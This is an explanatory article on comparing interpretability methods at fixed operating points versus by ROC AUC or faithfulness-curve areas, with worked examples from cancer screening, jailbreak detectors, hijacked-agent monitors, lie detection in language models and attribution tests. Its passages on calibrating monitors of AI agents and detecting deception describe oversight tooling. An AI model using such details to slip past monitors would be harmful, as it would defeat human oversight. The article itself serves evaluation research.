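# Comparing interpretability methods at matched operating points or by single summary scores

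## What are operating points and summary scores?

Interpretability methods are techniques for finding out what goes on inside a trained machine-learning model, such as which words of a prompt swayed its answer, which internal parts carry out a task, or whether its activations (the numbers it computes on the way to an answer) contain signs of deception. Researchers have developed many of these methods and need to compare them. They usually give each method a summary score, one number that averages its performance over every setting at which it could run. They can instead choose one setting, called an operating point, and compare the methods there, which can produce a different ranking.

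Suppose an auditor can use only one tool to detect jailbreaks, which are prompts that try to get a chatbot past its safety training. A person has to review every alarm, so she will accept false alarms on at most about 1% of harmless prompts. *Beyond AUROC* (Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues, 2026) tested several detectors that work from a model's internal activity. On Llama-3, an open chat model from Meta, the detector MTK has a better summary score than a plain linear probe, 0.962 against 0.938. But when both are set to a 1% false-alarm rate, the probe catches 42% of attacks and MTK catches 17%. At a 5% rate, MTK catches 74% and the probe catches 68%. (These catch rates are averages over twelve families of attack.) Tehabsim and colleagues say that their table is not a ranking of detectors, and nobody should use it to pick a product. On these figures, though, the better choice depends on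 the false-alarm rate the auditor will accept, which the summary score does not take into account.

### Counts, rates and the ROC curve

Medical screening has the same problem, and most of the vocabulary is easiest to learn there. *Performance and safety of a multi-cancer early detection test* (Nabavizadeh, McDonnell and colleagues, 2026) describes a study that gave a blood test to people aged 50 or over with no sign of cancer and followed them for a year. The results cover 32,007 people.

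| | Cancer within a year | No cancer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test positive | 173 | 114 | 287 |
| Test negative | 267 | 31,453 | 31,720 |
| Total | 440 | 31,567 | 32,007 |

The true-positive rate, or sensitivity, is the share of people with the disease whom the test flags (173 of 440, or 39.3%). The false-positive rate is the share of healthy people it flags (114 of 31,567, or 0.36%). Specificity is one minus the false-positive rate, or 99.64%. Prevalence is the share of people tested who have the disease (440 of 32,007, or about 1.4%).

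The share of positive results that are correct depends on prevalence. In this trial, 60% of the positive results were real cancers. If cancer were ten times rarer and the test's true and false positive rates stayed the same, only about 13% would be.

This blood test comes back as positive or negative, but most detectors produce a score, and somebody has to set a threshold. A lower threshold catches more real cases and raises more false alarms. Pepe, Longton and Janes (2009), in *Estimation and comparison of receiver operating characteristic curves*, write Y for the score and c for the threshold, so that

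TPR(c) = P(Y ≥ c | case) and FPR(c) = P(Y ≥ c | control).

The ROC (receiver operating characteristic) curve plots the true-positive rate against the false-positive rate as the threshold c changes. It runs from the corner where the detector flags nobody to the corner where it flags everybody, and a score that does no better than chance gives a straight diagonal between them. Each point on the curve is an operating point, meaning one threshold and the two rates it produces. Pepe and her co-authors write ROC(f) for the height of the curve at false-positive rate f. The auditor with the 1% budget wants to know ROC(0.01).

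The usual summary score is the area under the ROC curve, or ROC AUC. It equals the probability that a random case scores above a random control, with ties counting half. The 440 cancer patients and 31,567 healthy people in the table form about 13.9 million such pairs, and the area would be the share of pairs in which the patient scores higher. Random scoring gives an area of 0.5, and a perfect detector gives 1. Parodi, Verda and colleagues (2022) point out in *The clinical meaning of the area under a receiver operating characteristic curve* that the area is also the average sensitivity over every possible specificity, including specificities of little clinical relevance. Users of the test did not choose the weights in that average.

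The area depends only on how cases rank against controls, so prevalence does not affect it. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) describes a detector of AI agents that an attacker has taken over, with an apparently respectable ROC AUC of 0.879. When the threshold is set to catch 80% of attacks and attacks make up 2% of cases, the detector produces 12.2 false alerts for every true one.

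### Attributions, autoencoders, circuits and probes

An input attribution scores each part of an input by how much it contributed to the model's output. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (Huang and Chan, 2026) gives examples from a language model that labels film reviews as positive or negative. In a review that the model labels positive, the paper's own attribution method picks out "engrossing" and "never boring". In a negative review, it picks out "very little positive", while rival methods tend to pick out "positive" or the words near it, even though "positive" alone suggests the wrong label. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) describes two standard checks. Comprehensiveness is the drop in the model's prediction when one removes the top-scoring words. Sufficiency is the drop when one keeps only those words.

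A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network that rewrites a model's activations as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary, in the hope that a person can interpret each one. The usual measure of sparsity is L0, the average number of features active at once. The reconstruction loss measures the gap between the rewritten activations and the originals. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) compares two SAE designs trained on a toy model, each with a dictionary of 128 features. The L1 design, which penalises feature activity in general, had a loss of 0.0031 with 14.7 features active. The TopK design, which keeps only a set number of the strongest features, had a loss of 0.0003 with 12.9 active. TopK was both sparser and closer to the original, so it is preferable on those two measures without any need to choose an operating point, though comparisons are seldom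 this easy.

A circuit is a subset of a model's components and connections that researchers claim carries out some task. For example, a language model should continue "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". To test a proposed circuit for this task, researchers can replace all activations outside it with activations from a different sentence and check whether the model still favours "Mary". *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues) uses this task and three others to compare methods of finding circuits.

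A probe is a small classifier that takes a model's activations as input and gives a score for some property. The probes in *The Calls are Coming from Inside the Model* (2026) score a language model's calls to outside tools, and a higher score means the call is more likely to be wrong. The paper compares the probes across models by ROC AUC, which makes sense because some models make more errors than others and ROC AUC does not change with the error rate.

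### Detection curves and faithfulness curves

A probe's detection curve, most commonly a ROC curve, shows how missed cases relate to false alarms. Drawing it requires cases labelled by whether the tool call was actually wrong.

Researchers usually evaluate attributions, SAEs and circuits with a faithfulness curve instead. Faithfulness is how closely an explanation reproduces the model's behaviour when it replaces the full input or the full model. The curve plots faithfulness against the explanation's size, measured as the number of words kept, active features or connections in the circuit. For an SAE, the vertical axis is often reconstruction loss, where lower is better. Because the standard is the intact model's behaviour, the method works on real models, where the right words or connections are normally unknown.

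Faithfulness curves also have summary scores, some of which are called "AUC". *Do Feature Attributions Need Generative Flows?* (2026) reports a "deletion AUC", the area under the model's confidence curve as pixels are removed from an image in 100 steps, starting with the most important. A smaller area is better. *Don't Go Breaking My LLM* (2026) averages comprehensiveness and sufficiency over the top 10%, 20%, 30%, 40% and 50% of words or word pieces. Like the ROC AUC, these scores average over settings, but none of them is the probability that a case outranks a control.

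Whether a higher faithfulness curve is better depends on what is meant by a circuit. Mueller and colleagues note that people use the word for either the part of the model that does the task well or the smallest part that behaves as the whole model does, including its failures. Their benchmark therefore measures two areas, one under the faithfulness curve (larger is better) and one between the curve and the value 1, at which circuit and model behave alike (zero is best). They also found it unclear what the upper and lower bounds of faithfulness are, so they trained an extra model to contain a known circuit. This let them label each connection as inside or outside the circuit and compute an ROC AUC over connections. A circuit-finding method can thus have both a faithfulness curve and an ROC curve, but the ROC curve requires a model whose circuit is known in advance.

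To fix a point on a detection curve, an evaluator chooses the highest acceptable false-positive rate, finds the threshold that gives this rate on a sample of harmless cases, and measures the share of real cases that score above it. Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, calculates how large the sample must be. With m independent harmless cases, the chance that none falls in the top 5% of harmless scores is 0.95 to the power m, which first drops below 5% at m = 59. An evaluator therefore needs at least 59 harmless cases to set a finite threshold with 95% confidence that it keeps the false-positive rate within 5%. The actual rate can still exceed the chosen limit, as it did in a test on AI agents, where two monitors that Gao had set for a 10% limit gave false-positive rates of 18.7% and 20.0%. The rate also depends on the unit it is measured over. If an agent's task gives a monitor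 ten independent chances to raise an alarm, a 5% false-positive rate per chance becomes 40% per task.

On a faithfulness curve, one fixes the explanation's size, say at 20% of the words or an L0 of 30, and compares how faithful each method is there. For attributions, this only requires cutting each ranked list at the same length. Some SAEs are harder to match because their sparsity depends on a training penalty in ways that are difficult to predict. *SynthSAEBench* (2026) uses a controller that adjusts the penalty during training until L0 reaches the target. One can also fix the other axis on either curve, and compare how many false alarms each method raises when it catches 80% of cases, or how large an explanation must be to reach a given faithfulness.

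### How far the analogy with diagnostic tests goes

Medical researchers compare sensitivity at a fixed specificity because a test's sensitivity means little unless its specificity is known. *A Cost-Effective Two-Step Approach for Multi-Cancer Early Detection in High-Risk Populations* lists two cancer blood tests with nearly the same sensitivity, 49.9% for OncoSeek and 51.5% for Galleri. However, their specificities are 91.0% and 99.5%, so among 10,000 healthy people OncoSeek would give 900 false alarms and Galleri 50. The figures come from separate studies, so the patients differ as well. *Multi-analyte approach combining cfDNA sequencing and protein testing* reports three tests for ovarian cancer at the same 98% specificity, so their sensitivities of 81.2%, 84.1% and 91.3% are directly comparable.

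In screening, it makes sense to fix specificity, because nearly everybody is healthy and a false alarm can mean weeks of worry and an invasive procedure. *Prediagnostic detection of mesothelioma by circulating calretinin and mesothelin* gives this reason for setting a high specificity in advance. Pepe and colleagues object to the ROC AUC more generally, because it measures how well a test distinguishes the sick patient from the healthy one in a pair, and patients do not come to a clinic in such pairs. A doctor can use the share of cases the test will find at the false-positive rate she is willing to accept.

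The argument applies to explanations up to a point. Larger explanations are undesirable, as false alarms are, but a method can score better by producing them. An "explanation" that keeps every word of the review reproduces the model's answer exactly, just as a test that flags everybody misses no cancer. Huang and Chan found that methods could score better on an existing faithfulness measure simply by keeping more words. Comparing two methods at equal explanation size removes that advantage, much as comparing two tests at equal specificity removes the advantage of raising more false alarms.

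Everyone agrees that a lower false-positive rate is better, because each false positive is a mistake about a healthy person and the ideal number is zero. A smaller circuit is not always better. If the model really uses 200 connections for the task, a circuit with 50 is mistaken, even if it is much easier to read. Nobody knows the ideal L0 for a real language model either, and knowing the true features does not quite settle it. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) plots two measures of agreement with known features against L0. On four of five SAE designs, F1 fell steadily as more features became active, while MCC rose gently or levelled off.

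The size of an explanation also has different units in different methods. A 1% false-positive rate means the same thing for any two detectors tested on the same cases, but 1% of the words in a review is not comparable to 1% of the connections in a network. Equal size is a reasonable stand-in for equal effort by the reader only when the methods produce the same sort of object. Even then, two SAEs with equal L0 can differ in how hard their features are to understand.

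Medicine also has no agreed way to choose the point. In *Patients' & Healthcare Professionals' Values Regarding True- & False-Positive Diagnosis*, Boone, Mallett and colleagues (2013) asked people how many extra false positives they would accept from a scan that found one more bowel cancer in every 5,000 people screened. The median healthcare professional would accept 1,250, and the median patient 4,250, the highest number offered. Net benefit, a score that weighs false positives against true ones, can use such a preference to choose between tests, but somebody still has to supply the preference. Other researchers leave the choice to the reader. *Protein biomarkers and alternatively methylated cell-free DNA detect early stage pancreatic cancer*, for example, gives sensitivity at 90%, 95% and 98% specificity.

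Averaging over all operating points avoids having to choose one, and some purposes don't require a choice. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026), a study of lie detection in language models, uses the ROC AUC because it examines how well a model's activations separate true statements from lies at all, but it acknowledges that a working lie detector would need a strict limit on false positives. The auditor who can afford only one tool also needs it to work in practice, so she has to compare the candidates at a particular operating point. It remains open which point that should be, and whether it should be chosen by her, the developer, or the people whose harmless prompts are flagged. If nobody will choose, the remaining question is what information the average discards.

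## What does an area under a curve average over, and when does it mislead?

The two meanings of the ROC AUC given earlier can both be written as formulas. As an average of the true-positive rate over all false-positive rates, it is

AUC = ∫₀¹ ROC(f) df.

As a ranking probability, with Y again for the score, it is

AUC = P(Y_case > Y_control) + ½ P(Y_case = Y_control).

*The Meaning and Use of the Area under a Receiver Operating Characteristic (ROC) Curve* (Hanley and McNeil, 1982) showed that the area has this second meaning and that the older Wilcoxon statistic estimates the same quantity.

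The two formulas agree because averaging over harmless prompts is the same as averaging over false-positive rates. If we set the threshold at the score of a random harmless prompt, the true-positive rate is the share of attacks that score above it, which is also the chance that a random attack outranks that prompt. The prompt is equally likely to come anywhere in the ranking of harmless prompts, so the false-positive rate at that threshold is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1.

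False-positive rates above 10% make up 90% of an ROC curve's horizontal axis. An auditor who can tolerate false alarms on at most 1% of harmless prompts will use only a hundredth of the axis, which can add at most 0.01 to the area. Suppose a detector ranks 1% of harmless prompts above every attack, perhaps because they are questions from security researchers, and ranks the rest below every attack. Its area is 0.99, but it catches no attacks at any threshold that keeps false alarms under 1%.

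### Two detectors whose curves cross

A less extreme example uses ROC curves made of two straight lines each. Detector A's curve runs from (0, 0) to a corner at a false-positive rate of 1% and a true-positive rate of 70%, and then to (1, 1). Detector B's corner is at 10% and 95%. Adding the triangle under the first line to the trapezium under the second gives

A: ½ × 0.01 × 0.70 + 0.99 × ½ × (0.70 + 1) = 0.845

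B: ½ × 0.10 × 0.95 + 0.90 × ½ × (0.95 + 1) = 0.925.

| | Detector A | Detector B |
|---|---|---|
| ROC AUC | 0.845 | 0.925 |
| Attacks caught at a 1% false-positive rate | 70% | 9.5% |
| Attacks caught at a 10% false-positive rate | 72.7% | 95% |

B catches 9.5% of attacks at a 1% false-positive rate because the only way to run it at that rate is to take the alarms it raises at a 10% false-positive rate and review a random tenth of them. To catch 70% of attacks with B, the auditor would have to accept a false-positive rate of about 7.4%, or 737 false alarms per 10,000 harmless prompts, compared with 100 for A.

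For a curve with one corner, Parodi and colleagues show that the area is the average of sensitivity and specificity at that corner. A percentage point of either therefore counts equally. At their corners, B has 25 points more sensitivity than A and 9 points less specificity, so B has the larger area. In traffic with 10,000 harmless prompts and 10 attacks, B would catch two or three more attacks than A but raise 900 more false alarms, a trade that some auditors would accept but many would not.

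A's curve is higher up to a false-positive rate of 7.6%, and B's is higher after that. The area between the curves is 0.023 where A leads and 0.103 where B leads. If one curve lies on or above another throughout, its detector is at least as good at every false-positive rate and its area is at least as large. But a larger area shows only that the curve is higher somewhere. The same is true of other curves compared by area, including the faithfulness curves of circuits.

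Curves often cross. Hand (2009), in *Measuring classifier performance*, expects this because researchers mostly compare similar classifiers, often successive small improvements on the same one. He cites Provost, Fawcett and Kohavi, who compared a variety of classifiers on ten datasets in 1998 and found that only one dataset had a classifier that was best along the whole curve. Tehabsim and colleagues tested two jailbreak detectors whose curves also cross, somewhere between false-positive rates of 1% and 5%.

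Two detectors can even have equal areas but different strengths. He, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Four overlooked errors in ROC analysis*, describe two scores that cardiologists calculate from an electrocardiogram to locate where in the heart an abnormal rhythm starts. Both have an area of 0.74, but the transitional zone score does better at high false-positive rates and the R-wave duration index does better at low ones. They say that comparing areas is meaningful only when the curves do not cross, and they recommend adding other measures, such as a partial area, when they do. That goes slightly too far, because the area is still the ranking probability whatever the shape of the curve, so a researcher who only wants to know how well two groups separate can still use it. But when curves cross, the larger area does not show which detector is better at a given threshold.

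Some families of curves never cross. Parodi and colleagues discuss one with the formula

ROC(f) = Df / (Df + 1 − f),

where D is the odds of an alarm for a case divided by the odds of an alarm for a control, and stays the same at every threshold. A larger D gives a higher curve everywhere and a larger area, so within this family the area does settle every comparison. On curves of this kind, areas of 0.845 and 0.925 would correspond to catching about 11% and 27% of attacks at a 1% false-positive rate. A and B have the same two areas and catch 70% and 9.5%. The area is thus informative about a particular threshold only for someone who already knows the shape of the curve, and Parodi and colleagues advise testing the shape before relying on the area.

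### Hand's objection and the replies

Hand regards crossing curves as a well-known problem. His own objection is about the costs of errors, and he thinks it more serious. Let w be the cost of a miss divided by the cost of a miss plus the cost of a false alarm. At w = 0.5 the two errors are equally bad, and at w = 0.9 a miss is nine times as bad. If π is the prevalence, the expected loss per case at threshold c is

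w π (1 − TPR(c)) + (1 − w)(1 − π) FPR(c).

For each value of w, some threshold makes this loss smallest. Someone who does not know w can assign probabilities to its possible values, find the smallest loss for each, and average those losses using the probabilities as weights. Hand proved that the ROC area is an average of this kind. Weighting each threshold by the share of all scores (cases and controls together) that falls there gives an average loss of 2π(1 − π)(1 − AUC), so the detector with the larger area has the lower average loss.

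However, the value of w at which a given threshold is best depends on the detector's own scores, so the same rule for weighting thresholds implies different assumptions about w for different detectors. For A and B, the slope of each straight line gives the relative harm of the two errors at which the line's two ends are equally good, and the share of scores along the line gives the weight. Suppose there are as many attacks as harmless prompts. Judging A by its area then amounts to assuming a 35.5% chance that a missed attack is one-seventieth as bad as a false alarm, and a 64.5% chance that it is 3.3 times as bad. For B, the assumption is a 52.5% chance that it is about a tenth as bad and a 47.5% chance that it is 18 times as bad. But the harm from a missed attack doesn't depend on which detector missed it. Hand compares this to measuring one person's height in inches and another's in centimetres,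 and calling the one with the bigger number taller.

Hand's alternative, the H measure, uses one fixed distribution over w for every classifier. The default is a hump centred on w = 0.5, which he admits is arbitrary, and anyone who knows more about the costs should use their own distribution. (*A better Beta for the H measure of classification performance* (2012), by Hand and Anagnostopoulos, gives an improved version.) The two measures can rank classifiers differently. On a small dataset of bank customers, a model that used age, family and phone ownership had an area of 0.567 and an H of 0.038. A second model, which used housing and credit payments, had a larger area, 0.591, but a smaller H, 0.035. This example is weak evidence that the difference matters in practice, because both models are barely better than chance and their H values are almost the same.

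Flach, Hernández-Orallo and Ferri (2011), in *A Coherent Interpretation of AUC as a Measure of Aggregated Classification Performance*, accept Hand's derivation but reject the premise that users always choose the best threshold for their costs. Users may not know how to, and the best threshold may differ between datasets. Suppose instead that w is equally likely to take any value, and that the threshold is the score of a case picked at random, whatever the costs. With equal numbers of cases and controls, the expected loss is then ¼ + ½(1 − AUC), on a scale comparable to an error rate. The loss still falls as the area rises, and the assumption about costs is now the same for every detector. Even a perfect detector has a loss of ¼, because a threshold picked at random is often bad. Flach and colleagues add that Hand's default weights are no less arbitrary than equal ones.

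In *When is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve an appropriate measure...?*, Hand and Anagnostopoulos (2013) concede that the area is consistent when it averages over the share of cases flagged. Fixing that share makes sense in medical screening and fraud detection, they say, because staff can investigate only a limited number of cases. But the average gives every share equal weight, so an auditor would have to think herself as likely to review more than half of all prompts as less than half. Hand and Anagnostopoulos say that someone who knows the share in advance needs no average and should count the errors at that share.

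In a longer reply, *A Unified View of Performance Metrics*, Hernández-Orallo, Flach and Ferri (2012) argue that estimating a model's expected loss requires knowing how its users will set the threshold. They compare naive Bayes, a simple probabilistic classifier, with a decision tree. Naive Bayes has the larger area, 0.791 against 0.671, but its scores are worse as estimates of probability. If users leave the threshold at 0.5, the tree does better, with an expected loss of 0.375 against 0.510 for naive Bayes. If they instead flag a larger share of cases the more harmful a miss is, naive Bayes does better, with a loss of 0.188 against 0.248 for the tree. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues also complain that many people in machine learning have misread Hand as saying that the area is always flawed, when he objected to it only for users who choose the best threshold.

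The two sides agree on the mathematics but disagree about what to assume when nobody knows how the detector will be used. The auditor, however, knows that she will flag around 1% of prompts, and on either side's account the area gives nearly all its weight to settings she will never choose.

### Confidence scores in CT colonography

The area also depends on the scores used to compute it, and human scores can be poorly suited to this. In *Exploration of Analysis Methods for Diagnostic Imaging Tests*, Mallett, Halligan and colleagues (2014) studied ten radiologists who looked for polyps in CT scans of the colon. Each read scans of the same 107 patients, 60 of whom had polyps, with and without polyp-detection software. Radiologists normally report only whether they see a polyp. But the US Food and Drug Administration prefers the ROC area when it licenses such software, so the researchers also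 asked for a confidence score from 1 to 100 for each suspected polyp.

When a colon looked normal, the radiologists seldom gave any scores, so the statisticians had to enter zeros. According to Mallett and colleagues, only 15% to 47% of the patients, depending on the reader, then contributed to the curve. False alarms were also very rare. Without the software, the median radiologist raised them for 2 of the 107 patients. All the observed points therefore lay near the left edge of the plot, and a computer program had to extend the curve over the rest, where most of the area is. The choice of program greatly affected the result, as these areas for unassisted readings show.

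| Reader | No fitted curve (Wilcoxon) | DBM MRMC program | PROPROC program |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.724 | 0.814 | 0.814 |
| 2 | 0.737 | 0.922 | 0.952 |
| 3 | 0.732 | 0.887 | 0.887 |
| 5 | 0.589 | 0.469 | 0.641 |

Reader 4 raised no false alarms, and DBM MRMC could not fit a curve. The lowest and highest figures for reader 2 differ by 0.215, while the difference between two tests in published studies is typically about 0.07.

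With the software's help, reader 4 raised two false alarms, with confidence scores of 40 and 50, and the fitted area was 0.84. When the researchers changed both scores to 70, the area rose to 0.96. But giving healthy patients higher scores cannot raise the chance that a patient with polyps scores above them, so the increase must have come from the curve fitting.

The area and the diagnoses also led to different conclusions about whether the software helped. With it, readers 2 and 3 gained 21 and 22 points of sensitivity and lost 15 and 11 points of specificity, and their areas fell. Reader 1 gained no sensitivity and only 4 points of specificity, but had one of the largest rises in area. These cases are not typical, because Mallett and colleagues chose five of the ten readers who best illustrated the problems. The area can also be defended on the grounds that the software only made readers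 2 and 3 more willing to call something a polyp, which changed their threshold without helping them tell patients apart. Mallett and colleagues reply that a change of threshold still affects which patients are diagnosed correctly. Both points are fair, and which matters more depends on whether the question is about the software's ability to discriminate or about what happens to patients when hospitals use it.

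A probe scores every case, so researchers can calculate the area under its curve without entering zeros for unscored cases or fitting a curve. The area still averages over mostly irrelevant false-positive rates.

### When an area is the better choice

Halligan, Altman and Mallett (2015), in *Disadvantages of using the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve*, nevertheless think the area is useful in the early stages of assessing a test, especially one that does not rely on a person's judgement. At that stage nobody may know what threshold doctors will use or how common the disease will be among their patients. Halligan and colleagues want other measures once both are known and the test is ready for the clinic.

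The area needs no threshold, and any two researchers with the same scores will calculate the same value, provided they do not fit a curve. It is also harder to cherry-pick. If developers could choose which operating point to publish, detector A's developer would report the result at 1% and detector B's would report the result at 10%, and both detectors would look excellent. A shared operating point also prevents this, but only if somebody fixes it before seeing the results. *Calibrating multiplex serology for Helicobacter pylori*, a study of blood tests for a stomach bacterium, says the area avoids arbitrary thresholds, and in the next sentence warns about Hand's objection and crossing curves.

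Another advantage of the area is that it uses all the data. Parodi and colleagues compared two genes as markers of ovarian cancer, using 30 malignant samples and 23 normal ones. The areas were 0.625 and 0.839, a significant difference (p = 0.027). When they compared only the part of each curve with specificity above 80%, the difference was no longer significant (p = 0.141). Both curves were close to the regular shape for which curves never cross, so the whole area was a legitimate substitute for the partial one. With 23 normal samples, a single false positive is a rate of 4.3%, so the study could not have measured sensitivity at a false positive rate of 1%. A small study may have to report an area because it has too few negatives to measure anything more specific.

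A guide to ROC plots in the series *Statistics Notes* recommends first using the area to check that a test discriminates at all, then choosing a cut-off for clinical use. This works well for discarding useless detectors, but an auditor who kept only the detector with the largest area would discard A before looking at the 1% point. Even a detector with a mediocre area can be valuable. One that catches 30% of attacks with no false alarms, and ranks the remaining attacks no better than chance, has an area of only 0.65.

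## Should input attributions be compared with the same amount of input kept?

Researchers often compare input attributions by the area under a faithfulness curve, which averages over many explanation sizes. But a user normally sees an explanation of only one size, such as a review with a tenth of its words highlighted. Comparing methods with the same amount of input kept is fairer, because some scores rise when a method keeps more words, even random ones. Equal amounts still don't guarantee a fair comparison, and which method scores best can depend on the amount chosen.

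### Deletion and insertion tests

Hama, Mase and Owen (*Deletion and Insertion Tests in Regression Models*, 2022) trace deletion and insertion tests to a 2018 paper on image classifiers by Petsiuk and colleagues. A deletion test replaces pixels or words with a neutral value, starting with those the attribution method scored highest, and records the model's confidence in its original answer after each step. A good ranking makes confidence fall quickly, so a smaller area under the confidence curve is better. An insertion test starts from a neutral input and restores the real pixels or words in the same order. A good ranking then makes confidence rise quickly, so a larger area is better.

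Suppose a model classifies the ten-word review "An engrossing film with superb acting and a clever plot", and its confidence in "positive" is the share of the words "engrossing", "superb" and "clever" that remain. Method A ranks "engrossing" first but puts the other two last. Method B wrongly ranks "film" first, followed by the three words that matter.

| Words deleted | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 to 8 | 9 | 10 |
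|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence, method A | 1 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0 |
| Confidence, method B | 1 | 1 | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

To compute the area, join the points with straight lines and add up the ten strips underneath. Each strip is 0.1 wide and as high as the average of its two ends. With n words and confidence c(k) after k deletions,

area = (1/n) × Σ ½[c(k − 1) + c(k)], summed from k = 1 to n.

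This gives 0.617 for A and 0.25 for B, so B wins. But A is more useful to someone who will see only one highlighted word, because deleting A's top word cuts the confidence by a third, while deleting B's leaves it unchanged. The methods tie when two words are deleted, and B leads from three words on.

The insertion areas are 0.383 for A and 0.75 for B, each exactly one minus the deletion area. The two tests always agree when words contribute independently, because restoring the top words gains exactly as much confidence as deleting them loses. They can disagree when words interact, because insertion measures whether the top words are enough for the answer, while deletion measures whether the answer survives without them. Suppose the model is fully confident as long as any one of the three words remains. A then wins the insertion test by 0.95 to 0.85, because its first word is enough. B wins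 the deletion test, where lower is better, by 0.35 to 0.95, because confidence falls only after all three words are deleted and B deletes them sooner.

### What the areas depend on

The best possible area depends on how many words matter. If m of n words matter equally and contribute independently, the best deletion curve falls in a straight line over the first m words and then stays at zero. The area under it is m/(2n), and the best insertion area is 1 − m/(2n). A perfect ranking therefore gets a deletion area of 0.15 when three words in ten matter and 0.30 when six do. A random ranking averages 0.5 in both cases.

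Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023) demonstrated this limit in *AttributionLab*, using an image network whose weights they set by hand so that they knew which pixels affected its output. The network counted white pixels, and they adapted the tests to it. Three attribution methods (Integrated Gradients, DeepSHAP and LRP) reached the best possible result, an insertion area of 0.9754 and a deletion area of 0.0246. By the formula above, about 4.9% of the pixels affected the output.

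This limit is the same for every method on a given input, so it can't change how the methods rank on that input. It can mislead anyone who compares areas across datasets or treats 1 as a perfect score. It also affects averages over many inputs. When nearly every word matters equally, even a perfect ranking of the words scores close to 0.5, so such inputs hardly separate good methods from bad ones.

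A single area is also hard to interpret. In an example from Hama and colleagues, a classifier recognises an albatross and the deletion area is 0.27, which they take to mean that about 27% of the pixels must be removed before the classifier completely stops recognising the bird. That would be exact if confidence stayed at 1 and then fell to zero all at once. In the ten-word review, the best deletion area is 0.15, but confidence reaches zero only after 30% of the words have been removed. Hama and colleagues also prove that the area between an insertion curve and a matching deletion curve averages zero under random ordering, even when features interact, so this score has a fixed chance level.

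Results also depend on the value that replaces removed pixels. Petsiuk and colleagues inserted pixels into a blurred image rather than a plain grey one, on which an oval patch might look like a balloon. In a second experiment, Zhang and colleagues built a network that responded erratically to unfamiliar colours. Its normal background was nearly black, but the tests replaced pixels with pure black, a common choice. The researchers ranked eight attribution methods by insertion area and again by how well each found the pixels that mattered. The correlation between the two rankings was 0.02, and the same comparison for deletion gave 0.47. When they removed the erratic response, the correlations rose to 0.42 and 0.61. Matching the amount of input did not prevent the problem, since the tests replaced the same number of pixels for every method at each step. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* says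 that evaluations on the same benchmarks have reached incompatible conclusions about which method is most faithful, and it recommends that researchers always report choices such as the replacement value.

Tests on ordinary image classifiers also produced conflicting rankings. In *Making Sense of Dependence*, Novello, Fel and Vigouroux (2022) compared their own method, HSIC, with Petsiuk and colleagues' RISE. On the classifier ResNet50, HSIC had the better deletion area (0.105 against 0.114), but RISE had the better insertion area (0.554 against 0.481). The same was true on the other three classifiers they tried. They suggest this may be because HSIC's maps are sharp, so deleting their top regions quickly removes the main evidence, while RISE's maps are more spread out, so insertion restores useful secondary details early.

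This pattern may not hold for text. In language-model tests by Huang and Chan, the method with more spread-out scores did best when the test removed high-scoring words, and methods with more concentrated scores did well when the test kept them. The ten-word example suggests one reason the direction can vary: its result depends on whether one piece of evidence can replace another. In either case, the area from one test partly reflects how well the spread of a map's scores suits that test.

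### How keeping more words raises the score

Deletion and insertion tests remove or restore the same number of words for every method at each step. But they use only the order of the scores, and deleting words outright can leave text unlike anything the model saw in training. *Incorporating Attribution Importance for Improving Faithfulness Metrics* (Zhao and Aletras, 2023) proposed two softer tests that use the scores themselves, Soft-NC for comprehensiveness and Soft-NS for sufficiency. Huang and Chan found that the soft tests don't hold the amount of input equal.

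Both tests need a score s between 0 and 1 for each token (a word or piece of a word). The sufficiency test keeps each token with probability s and otherwise replaces its internal representation with zeros. The comprehensiveness test keeps each token with probability 1 − s, so it tends to remove the high-scoring ones. Each test then measures how far the model's predicted probabilities for the next token have moved from the original ones, using the Hellinger distance, which is 0 when two distributions are identical and 1 when they have nothing in common. If D₀ is the distance with every token zeroed, then

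Soft-NS = max(0, D₀ − D(top tokens kept)) / D₀

Soft-NC = D(top tokens removed) / D₀.

The sufficiency test keeps an expected number of tokens equal to the sum of their scores, so a method can keep more of the input by giving higher scores, whether or not it ranks the tokens well. A method that gives every token a score of 1 gets 1 on both tests, because the sufficiency test keeps the whole input and the comprehensiveness test removes all of it.

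Huang and Chan correct this by raising each method's scores to a power α, chosen so that the average score equals a target share π:

(1/m) × Σ sᵢ^α = π, where m is the number of tokens.

A power below 1 increases the scores, and a power above 1 decreases them. A computer finds the right power for each input and method by trial and error. Huang and Chan call the corrected tests π-Soft-NC and π-Soft-NS.

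Suppose a method scores the three sentiment words in the earlier review at 0.36 each and the other seven words at 0.01 each. This ranking is perfect, but the uncorrected test keeps only 1.15 words on average, and each sentiment word survives 36% of the time. Random scores between 0 and 1 keep five words on average, so each sentiment word survives 50% of the time and random scoring looks better. The corrected test raises each set of scores to a power α, chosen so that a quarter of the words are kept on average. For the first method, α = 0.5 turns 0.36 into 0.6 and 0.01 into 0.1, which gives an average of 0.25 across the ten words. Random scores need an α of about 3. Each sentiment word then survives 60% of the time with the first method and 25% with random scores.

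Raising scores to a power preserves their order but changes the gaps between them, so a different correction with the same average could give a different result. It also leaves zero scores at zero, so if a method gives exactly zero to 40% of the tokens, no power can make the test keep more than 60% of the tokens.

### What happened when the amounts were equal

Huang and Chan first ran the uncorrected tests on IMDb film reviews, using an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. Grad-ELLM is their own method.

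| Method | Expected words kept | Uncorrected Soft-NS |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-ELLM | 62 | 0.138 |
| Random scores | 80 | 0.132 |
| Integrated Gradients | 18 | 0.089 |
| DeepLIFT | 20 | 0.087 |
| Saliency | 21 | 0.087 |
| Input×Gradient | 19 | 0.086 |
| Attention | 17 | 0.052 |
| Value Zeroing | 8 | 0.032 |

Random scores ranked second, ahead of six real attribution methods, and the top two methods were the two that kept the most words. Random scores average 0.5, so they keep about half the words, and 80 words kept implies reviews of about 160 words. The test therefore compared random scores that kept half the review with Value Zeroing scores that kept about 5%.

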